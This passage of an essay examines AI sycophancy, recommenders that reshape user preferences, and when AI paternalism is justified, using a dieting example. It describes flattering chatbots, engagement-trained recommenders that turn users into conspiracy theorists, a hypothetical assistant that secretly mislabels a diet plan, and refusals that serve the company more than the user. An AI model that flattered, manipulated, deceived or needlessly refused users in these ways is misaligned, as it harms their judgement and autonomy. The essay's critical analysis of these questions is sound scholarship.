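Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, asked people how their lives were going. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Those with the flattering chatbot spent no less time with other people, but at the end they rated their satisfaction with their real social life at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those with the neutral one. This seemed to be partly because the flattering chatbot made them feel almost as well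 understood as their friends and family did.

In a separate study, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, and 54.6% chose to keep talking to the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice. The preference for flattery is hard to reconcile with the answers of a different group of participants, who had said beforehand that they wanted emotional support and praise much more from people close to them than from an AI system.

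A difference of 0.19 on a seven-point scale is small, and a satisfaction rating can fall because a person's standards have risen. Still, these participants reported being less satisfied, and most people who could compare the three chatbots picked the kind that lowered satisfaction.

The newest experiments disagree about how far people's preference for agreeable chatbots extends. In one that Braden Hall and William Hart published in October 2026, 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. According to Lee's Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026), those with an agreeable chatbot enjoyed it more and were keener to use it again, while those with one that challenged them felt they had learned more. A popular chatbot on its default settings had much the same effects as the agreeable one.

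Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 people to make decisions on topics such as investments, charitable giving and public policy. Their ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Yet talking to it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and improved their accuracy on questions with a right answer. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82.3% expected people to move further apart. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more flattering, people found it less useful and less enjoyable.

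Both sets of results could be right. Someone forecasting the stock market wants a correct answer, and praise gets in the way. But someone who has just quarrelled with his sister may want to hear that he was right. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that ordinary chatbots may already flatter people about as much as people want. If so, competition for users won't make chatbots more or less flattering.

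### When the system changes what people want

In the discussion so far, the person's preferences stayed fixed while a company measured them badly. But what people see and hear also changes what they want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked which preferences an AI system should serve when its own actions can change them.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want a recommender to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him one anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Suppose he scores each one by the preferences he has at the time, giving the first −100 and each later one +100. His total is zero after two and positive after three. So if developers train a recommender to maximise the total score over a long enough period, the highest-scoring policy is to convert him. According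 to Carroll and colleagues, recommenders that learn from engagement over time work roughly like this.

The obvious remedy is to score everything by Bob's original preferences. The recommender would then leave him alone, but the same rule could keep him illiterate because of a dislike of lessons that he would have lost by taking them. Suppose Bob can't read and hates the idea of lessons, and an app keeps offering them. He scores the first lesson at −100, comes to love reading, and scores each later lesson at +100. The numbers are the same as in the recommender case, but most people would think the later Bob is the better judge here.

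Carroll and colleagues observe that retelling the story without changing the mathematics can reverse people's verdict. Neither the earlier nor the later preferences provide a neutral standard, because choosing between them requires a view about reading and conspiracy theories, or at least about which ways of changing someone's mind are legitimate. Saying that lessons inform Bob and conspiracy theories mislead him may not settle the choice, because he may have learned no fact that made him love novels, just as the women who watched SEWA's videos may have learned no fact that made them more confident.

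Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for handling such changes and found faults in all of them. The most cautious rule lets a system act only if every set of preferences the person might come to have would favour that action over doing nothing. It protects Bob from the conspiracy theories, but it also denies him the lessons. The other rules either permit influence that seems objectionable or are also too cautious. Looking only one step ahead doesn't remove the problem, since a misleading headline can get a click at once and disappoint the reader later.

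The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues has since provided some evidence of gradual change. Participants with the flattering chatbot felt better understood by it over the weeks, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations. But nobody had trained that chatbot to raise its ratings by changing its users, so the trial doesn't show whether systems learn to do this.

### The case against serving preferences

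Tan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target. They criticise assumptions they call preferentist: people act more or less to satisfy their preferences, rational agents maximise expected utility, an AI system working for one person should satisfy her preferences, and one working for many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

Their main argument against the third assumption is that preferences aren't basic. People form them as they go, from values that may conflict and that they may not know how to weigh. A woman deciding whether to move abroad for work or stay near her father may have no settled preference for a system to discover. Her preferences will also change, sometimes because she learns something and sometimes because her values or circumstances change. Idealising her preferences accounts for the first kind of change, but it doesn't determine which values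 a system should serve after the second. Tan and colleagues cite Sen and Nussbaum on people whose preferences adapt to having few options.

Tan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose AI system should instead meet the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits that it may not know what the person wants, and on a hard choice it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It gives her values priority over a passing request and doesn't manipulate those values. It also respects other people, so it might try to dissuade a man who wants to hurt someone out of anger. Developers would still train it on people's judgements, but they would treat those judgements as evidence of what good assistance is. Tan and colleagues think existing methods already work this way, even if their inventors describe them differently.

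This proposal explains what is wrong with flattery better than a preference theory does. A friend who always agrees with you is a poor adviser, even if you like him best. But the proposal includes no method for getting better evidence. If the people who compare answers reward agreement because it feels helpful, a chatbot will learn to flatter, whether its developers call the target "preferences" or "good assistance".

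A preferentist can also reply that most people would want a good assistant if they thought about it, so the standard still rests on their preferences. This is plausible for honesty, but less plausible when someone wants a chatbot to carry out his requests without offering an opinion on his deeper values. Tan and colleagues would have everyone with a stake negotiate the standards, but he might be outvoted, like the woman who preferred pilgrimages to a school.

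### Why defer to users all the same?

There are good reasons to let the user have his way. One is humility about how little an AI system may know of someone's situation. When a woman asks for help with a resignation letter, a chatbot may have three paragraphs to go on, while she has years of experience of the job. People who decide for strangers also tend to assume that others share their tastes, as the patient participants in the Cologne experiment did, and developers are not obviously immune to this.

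An AI system that defers to people's expressed preferences is easier to hold to account. If a woman asks for a resignation letter, she can see whether she got one. If the system instead writes a letter asking for a transfer, because its makers think people resign too hastily, she may not notice the change. Even if she does, she can't easily tell whether they made it for her good or for somebody's profit.

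The third reason is distrust of companies. By 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann note, ChatGPT had a billion weekly users, so one firm's mistaken idea of a good life could affect more people than most governments can. Firms also earn more when people keep using their products, so a firm allowed to judge what is good for its users may choose whatever keeps them subscribed. Tan and colleagues have a similar fear about building one powerful system to serve the preferences of all humanity. They expect that its makers' values would prevail, which they call "a tyranny of creator values".

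These are strong reasons to do what people ask, but much weaker reasons to maximise clicks or ratings. A company that maximises them decides which of a user's reactions to count, a decision that deference was supposed to leave to her. She usually can't see that decision or object to it. If a man tells a feed to stop showing him politics and gets more of it because he lingers on angry posts, he can reasonably complain that the company isn't deferring to him.

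People's instructions can conflict with their reactions, so following instructions is not enough to serve their preferences. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot to challenge her, then gives its challenges low ratings. If the company trains on her ratings, the chatbot will go back to agreeing with her. If the company holds her to her instruction, it favors her earlier preference over her present one, and she may have changed her mind for a good reason. The chatbot could point out the conflict and ask her which she wants, but she might answer differently just after a quarrel than she would the next morning.

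## Can AI systems aim at wellbeing or capability without paternalism?

An assistant that aims to please its users may flatter them, and one that simply follows instructions may help them do things they regret. Developers could instead aim at what is good for a user, or at expanding what she is able to do. They would then have to answer Arneson's question about goods that a person gives no weight to.

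Nadia, a nurse, wants to lose weight before her sister's wedding in three weeks, and asks an AI assistant for a diet of 600 calories a day. A diet that strict can cause fainting and gallstones, and doctors who prescribe one monitor patients closely. The assistant has no information about her beyond what she has typed. It defers to what she wants if it writes the plan at once, but if it refuses, it seems to put its makers' view of what is good for her ahead of her own.

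### Guidance that the user has authorised

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI safety research has concentrated on preventing harm, and that a system can avoid every harm on a checklist and still do its users little good. The group includes researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They want developers to build systems that stay safe and actively support human flourishing, and they compare such a system to a good lawyer. A client pays for the lawyer's judgement as well as her obedience, but still makes the final decision.

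They describe virtues as helping people reach worthwhile goals, which brings satisfaction and happiness, but they don't choose between theories of wellbeing. Their description is often true, but the choice of theory matters most when one of these things doesn't bring the others, as may happen with Nadia. The diet would give her something she wants but put her health at risk, so whoever trains the assistant has to decide how much each should count.

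To avoid paternalism, Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to bring her immediate actions into line with her own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals. Suppose Nadia once had an eating disorder and told the assistant last year to talk her out of extreme diets. It can remind her of that today because she authorised it to. If she never asked for this and it quietly steers her towards salads, its makers are imposing their goals on her. Users who want a system that just follows instructions should be able to have one.

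This improves on Thaler and Sunstein's proposal to make people better off "as judged by themselves", because the assistant has a record of the person's judgement and doesn't have to guess. But the record can go out of date, and Nadia may have recovered since last year. A woman who has learned to value her own obedience might also authorise an assistant to help her obey. Laukkonen and colleagues don't want systems to satisfy every preference, appropriate or not, yet they also want individuals and communities to choose the goals. They suggest that organisations could base systems on values that recur across cultures, such as bodily safety, relationships and the ability to exercise agency. This short list is much like Nussbaum's, and they concede that not everybody accepts it.

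They also leave several questions about paternalism open. When may a system, for the sake of a user's longer-term flourishing, resist what she says she wants? What should happen if its assessment of her flourishing contradicts her own? Who has the standing to define flourishing, and who is accountable, and to whom, if the system fails? Consent answers the first question for people who have given it, but most people who ask a chatbot about a diet have authorised it only to answer.

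### Measuring flourishing

Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests, to compare models. Laukkonen and colleagues mention the Flourishing AI Benchmark, but point out that current tests of this kind mostly score a model's reply to a single question. Such a test could show whether a model warns Nadia about fainting, but not whether she was healthier a month later or had started to consult the assistant before every meal.

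They therefore want researchers to follow users over time and record changes in mood, loneliness, autonomy and skill. Because that is slow, they also look for early signs of long-term benefit, such as whether an assistant helps someone finish a task and learn to do it alone. This makes sense for a student, but a shopkeeper who wants a working spreadsheet may not want to learn to build one. An assistant that built it for him would, by this measure, have served him badly.

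Researchers typically measure flourishing along several dimensions, such as health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. A benchmark that combined them into one score would need weights. Publishing each score separately would avoid the weighting, but a company that trains a model to do well on all of them still has to decide how much of one to give up for another.

Some researchers would accept any AI reply that falls within a range of reasonable moral views, instead of comparing it with one correct answer. This leaves room for disagreement about how to live, but someone still has to decide whether helping with a 600-calorie diet falls within the range.

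### What two developers have published

*Claude's Constitution* is a document that the AI company Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models. In it, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should give "appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user" and do so "without being paternalistic or dishonest". They want Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone plans something legal but very dangerous, Claude can express concern but should accept that the decision is theirs.

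Their test for reliance on an assistant is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. This gives a better answer about the shopkeeper than a test of his skills, since he would presumably be happy never to learn the skills himself. The test also relies on an idealised preference, so the assistant has to estimate what he would think after reflecting.

Askell and Carlsmith also appeal to "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about how to be good for someone. They write that people generally see flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as corrosive, moralising as disrespectful, and honesty and support for a person's growth as signs of care. Most of this concerns how to treat people, and someone can accept it without having a view on whether a life with books is better than one without. "Growth" is an exception, because people who disagree about how to live will also disagree about what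 counts as growing.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* puts more emphasis on freedom. It describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers", and aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. It also includes defaults, some of which users can change, and rules to reduce harm. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a post about an earlier version, says its models should help users "make their own best decisions", giving critical feedback where appropriate but not steering them towards an agenda. In December 2025 OpenAI added separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, which *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) justifies by teenagers' different developmental needs. That is a familiar reason for soft paternalism, although a program that can't see its user may mistake an adult for a teenager.

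Both companies' principles seem to favour warning Nadia, offering her a safer plan and leaving the decision to her. They give less guidance about whether to write the 600-calorie plan if she still wants it. OpenAI limits its commitment to autonomy to what is safe, and Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to weigh possible harm, the person's consent and her vulnerability. A cautious refusal might also protect the company more than Nadia. Askell and Carlsmith worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when that isn't in the person's interest, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. But they also want Claude to weigh damage to Anthropic's reputation and finances, so a user can't tell from a refusal whose interests it serves.

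These documents are evidence of what the companies intend. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match their intentions.

### Capabilities as the goal

An assistant could aim at what people are able to do and be, and leave them to decide how to live. In 2020, Gabriel discussed a similar aim, aligning AI with a person's wellbeing, which he linked to core capabilities such as health and education. He thought people disagree less about the main elements of wellbeing than about what it is rational to want. He also thought it an advantage that such a system would not assist in self-harm. Nadia's complaint, however, is about this same feature, since the system might refuse her the diet for her own good.

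Gabriel found the proposal incomplete for a different reason. An action such as stealing can be in a person's interest without the person being entitled to do it. A system that served people's interests would therefore still need principles for settling conflicts between those interests. He also noted that developers train many systems to maximise a reward, which suits theories that tell us to maximise some good. Training a system to give everyone enough of several things, as Nussbaum's thresholds require, is harder.

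Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, use Nussbaum's list to examine AI tools rather than to steer their users. They ask how a tool affects the ten capabilities, and what a person must already have to benefit from it. In their example, a company that delivers meals to people with diabetes uses a program to choose patients from their medical records. The designers may assume that everyone has a freezer and a microwave, which would exclude people without secure housing. They may also leave out records that are hard to digitise, many of which may come from poorer areas.

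A list used in this way is hardly paternalistic. It helps the company find people it has overlooked, and they can refuse the meals. Ratti and Graves add that adults make their own choices about food, so delivering meals without considering those choices would be ineffective. But the method is less helpful for Nadia, who has a kitchen and a phone, and whose request puts one part of her life in conflict with another.

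### London and Heidari's conditions

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, extend Sen's notation into a formal model that can represent her situation. Q is a person's capability set, and Q* is the part of it in which she reaches a minimum level of every basic capability, with the basic capabilities taken from Nussbaum's list. Her considered values, v, give each combination of functionings in Q a separate score for each of her goals in life, and these scores are not added up. Her "maximal" lives are the combinations in Q for which no other combination in Q is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one.

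An interaction with an AI system is permissible only if it meets two conditions:

1. It leaves Q* non-empty, so that she can still reach the minimum on every basic capability.
2. For each of her maximal lives, it leaves her some option that is at least as good by every one of her goals.

To count as assistance, the interaction must meet both conditions and also improve either her access to basic capabilities or her maximal lives. London and Heidari call the benefit weak if the interaction only gives her more of what she happens to want at the moment.

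In the table, Nadia's goals are to look the way she wants at the wedding and to be well enough to work. The scores are invented.

| Option | Wedding | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Crash diet | 4 | 1 |
| Moderate diet | 3 | 4 |
| No diet | 1 | 4 |

The moderate diet beats no diet, but neither the moderate diet nor the crash diet beats the other, so both are maximal. An assistant that controlled her grocery orders and blocked the crash diet would violate the second condition, because nothing else gives her a 4 for the wedding. A chatbot that declined to write the plan would probably not violate it, since she could find one elsewhere.

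Writing the plan doesn't violate the first condition either. Nadia could still eat properly, and London and Heidari assess the options a person has before she chooses, not what happens to her afterwards. This protects people who knowingly put something else ahead of their health, but it also means the two conditions would let an assistant give Nadia a plan likely to put her in hospital. Ruling that out would require a further principle.

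Perhaps Nadia hasn't realised that she will be faint and irritable at the wedding. If her informed score for the crash diet is then only 2 for the wedding, the moderate diet beats it on both goals, and an assistant could block it without violating the second condition. It might, for instance, give her a plan for 1,200 calories and label it 600. London and Heidari allow this sort of paternalism towards a competent adult only if four things are true:

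1. The helper knows what she would choose if she were well informed and thinking carefully about her own values.
2. She is ignorant of some fact that would change her choice.
3. There is no way to tell her in the circumstances.
4. The burdens of interfering don't outweigh the risk to her of missing the better option.

Their model case is a man who drags a friend off the wrong train just before it leaves. The false label fails the third test, because the assistant is already talking to Nadia and can tell her. It probably fails the first as well, since the assistant knows little about her. In ordinary conversation, the third test rules out nearly all paternalism by chatbots.

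London and Heidari give examples of AI systems that pass the four tests, such as software that a man installs before a night out to stop himself from sending drunken messages. But when he reaches for his phone, he may know every relevant fact and just not care, in which case the software would fail the second test. The software is justified because he asked for it while sober, so consented guidance explains this case better than the four tests do.

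The model also separates paternalism from other wrongs. If the assistant's makers threatened to cut off Nadia's access to her medical records unless she followed the moderate diet, that would be coercion. If they steered her towards a partner's meal-replacement shakes for the commission, that would be exploitation, even if the shakes did her no harm. Domination is the broader category, covering any case in which someone has enough power over a person's information or circumstances to get her to choose what he wants, whatever she values.

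London and Heidari answer the original dilemma by using a list to decide what must be available to a person and her own values to decide which available life is best. They also keep the scores for different goals separate, so an assistant needn't say which diet is better for Nadia when her goals conflict.

The dilemma returns when an assistant offers reading lessons to a woman who has no wish to read. In this model, the assistant has given her a meaningful benefit because she has gained access to a basic capability. London and Heidari would tell her that everyone has an interest in being able to form, pursue and revise a plan of life. If she prefers to follow her husband in everything, she may reply that she has no such interest. Their answer is still a good reason not to cut her off from lessons, but it doesn't show that lessons would make her life better.

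The other difficulty is that the model defers to her considered values even if they are adaptive, and treats them as fixed, though a long series of conversations with an assistant might change them.

### More options, without guessing what for

An assistant could avoid judging both people's goals and their lives if it only tried to increase what they can bring about. Researchers who work on artificial agents have a measure for this, which they call empowerment. Let A be the actions a person might take over some period and S the state of the world at the end of it. Her empowerment is the channel capacity between them:

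empowerment = the maximum of [H(S) − H(S | A)] over all the ways she might choose her actions

Here H(S) measures how uncertain the later state is, and H(S | A) measures how uncertain it remains once we know what she did. The difference is how much information her actions carry about the later state, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

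If each of her actions has one certain result, her empowerment is log₂ N bits, where N is the number of different states she can reach. An assistant that increases that number from four to eight raises her empowerment from 2 bits to 3, whether or not she wants any of the new states.

When results are uncertain, the measure reflects how reliably a person can choose among her options, as well as how many she has. If a wheelchair user's lift has two buttons, up and down, but goes the wrong way one time in ten, she can reach two floors but has only about 0.53 bits of empowerment. Repairing the lift raises this to 1 bit, although she can reach no new floor. If the lift ignored the buttons and moved at random, she would have no empowerment. This fits the idea that a person should control her life rather than depend on luck or somebody's goodwill.

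Like Sugden's view of opportunity, empowerment works as a standard for people who have learned to want too little. By that standard, learning to read is a gain even for a woman who doesn't want to learn.

But the measure of empowerment depends heavily on how a designer describes the world. Suppose a program treats each of ten pens in a drawer as pointing either left or right. There are 1,024 possible arrangements, so someone who can turn the pens has 10 bits of empowerment. A free choice among 500 careers gives just under 9 bits. A sensible designer would leave out the pens, but that requires a view about which differences matter, and users may not share it. Measuring freedom by counting options raises the same difficulty.

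London and Heidari object to a related claim, that we increase a person's moral freedom whenever we expand her options. A voice-controlled speaker gives people the new option of playing music without picking up a phone, but it brings many of them no closer to anything they care about. A system could also take away an option someone treasures and offset the loss with trivial ones. If someone loses the one option she loves out of eight and gains two she doesn't want, her empowerment rises by about 0.17 bits.

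Maximising empowerment is also not neutral between ways of life. People who marry, have children or take religious vows often mean to close off other options. A system that tried to keep as many states as possible within reach would have a reason to discourage them, and would thereby impose a preference for keeping one's options open. In Nadia's case, the result depends on the period the designer chooses. The crash diet may let her reach a state within three weeks that she otherwise could not, but over a year an illness might put many more out of reach.

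Giving one person more control can also reduce another's. If an assistant gives a husband remote control of every lock in the house, his empowerment rises, but his wife may no longer be able to leave. A designer has to decide whose empowerment counts and how to weigh one person's against another's. Gabriel thought a theory of interests could not answer this kind of question alone.

Empowerment seems more useful as a warning sign than as a goal. When someone becomes able to do much less, an assistant has good reason to stop and ask whether she intended that.

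### An assistant is not a state

An assistant can ask Nadia why she wants to lose weight and whether she has dieted like this before, while the people who write a constitution can't interview every citizen. It can also adapt to each person, planning one woman's pilgrimage and teaching her neighbour to read, whereas a village that can afford only a school or subsidised pilgrimages has to disappoint somebody. If Nadia finds the assistant preachy, she can switch to another, which she can't do with her government.

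These differences make the charge of paternalism much weaker. An assistant that gives its opinion and then does as the user asks is more like a frank friend than an official. But Askell and Carlsmith count unnecessary questions as a fault in simple tasks, and the wording of a question can push people towards an answer, as "Would you like a safe plan?" could push Nadia towards saying yes.

The person an AI system affects may not be the one who can switch it off. In one of London and Heidari's examples, an older woman's children install a device in her home that watches her and reports to them. They care most about her safety, but she may care more about her privacy. A system also becomes harder to stop using as people come to depend on it. If most employers advertised through one AI service, a job seeker could hardly refuse its terms.

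The number of users also matters. If an assistant with a billion users changed the minds of one in a thousand of them about having children, it would affect a million people. Askell and Carlsmith give this reach as a reason for Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because nudging so many people could make their opinions more alike.

Critics can read a government's posters and object to them, because the posters are public and the same for everyone. An AI assistant tailors its advice to one person in private, and that person can't see what it tells others. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion, and not to mislead them by selective emphasis. This kind of rule is promising because it limits persuasion without ranking ways of living, but it is hard to enforce when the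 assistant has to choose which two of twenty true facts about dieting to mention.

Citizens can also vote a government out. Companies have begun to consult the public about their models, but they still make the final decision. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about a thousand people to help draft principles for a model. OpenAI surveyed a similar number and changed parts of its Model Spec, but it rejected some proposals as too risky. In some places the state decides. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, Chinese law requires generative AI to follow the "core socialist values" that the Communist Party sets. An assistant can then bring a government's view of the good life into private conversations that no official could join.

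Nadia may hear all the warnings and still want help with her 600-calorie diet. A friend who openly declined to help would be judging her plan but not stopping her. An assistant can do the same, and one refusal leaves her free to look elsewhere. But if a few companies supply nearly everyone's assistants, and those assistants all refuse for the same reason, her situation is much closer to living under a ban, even without a law.
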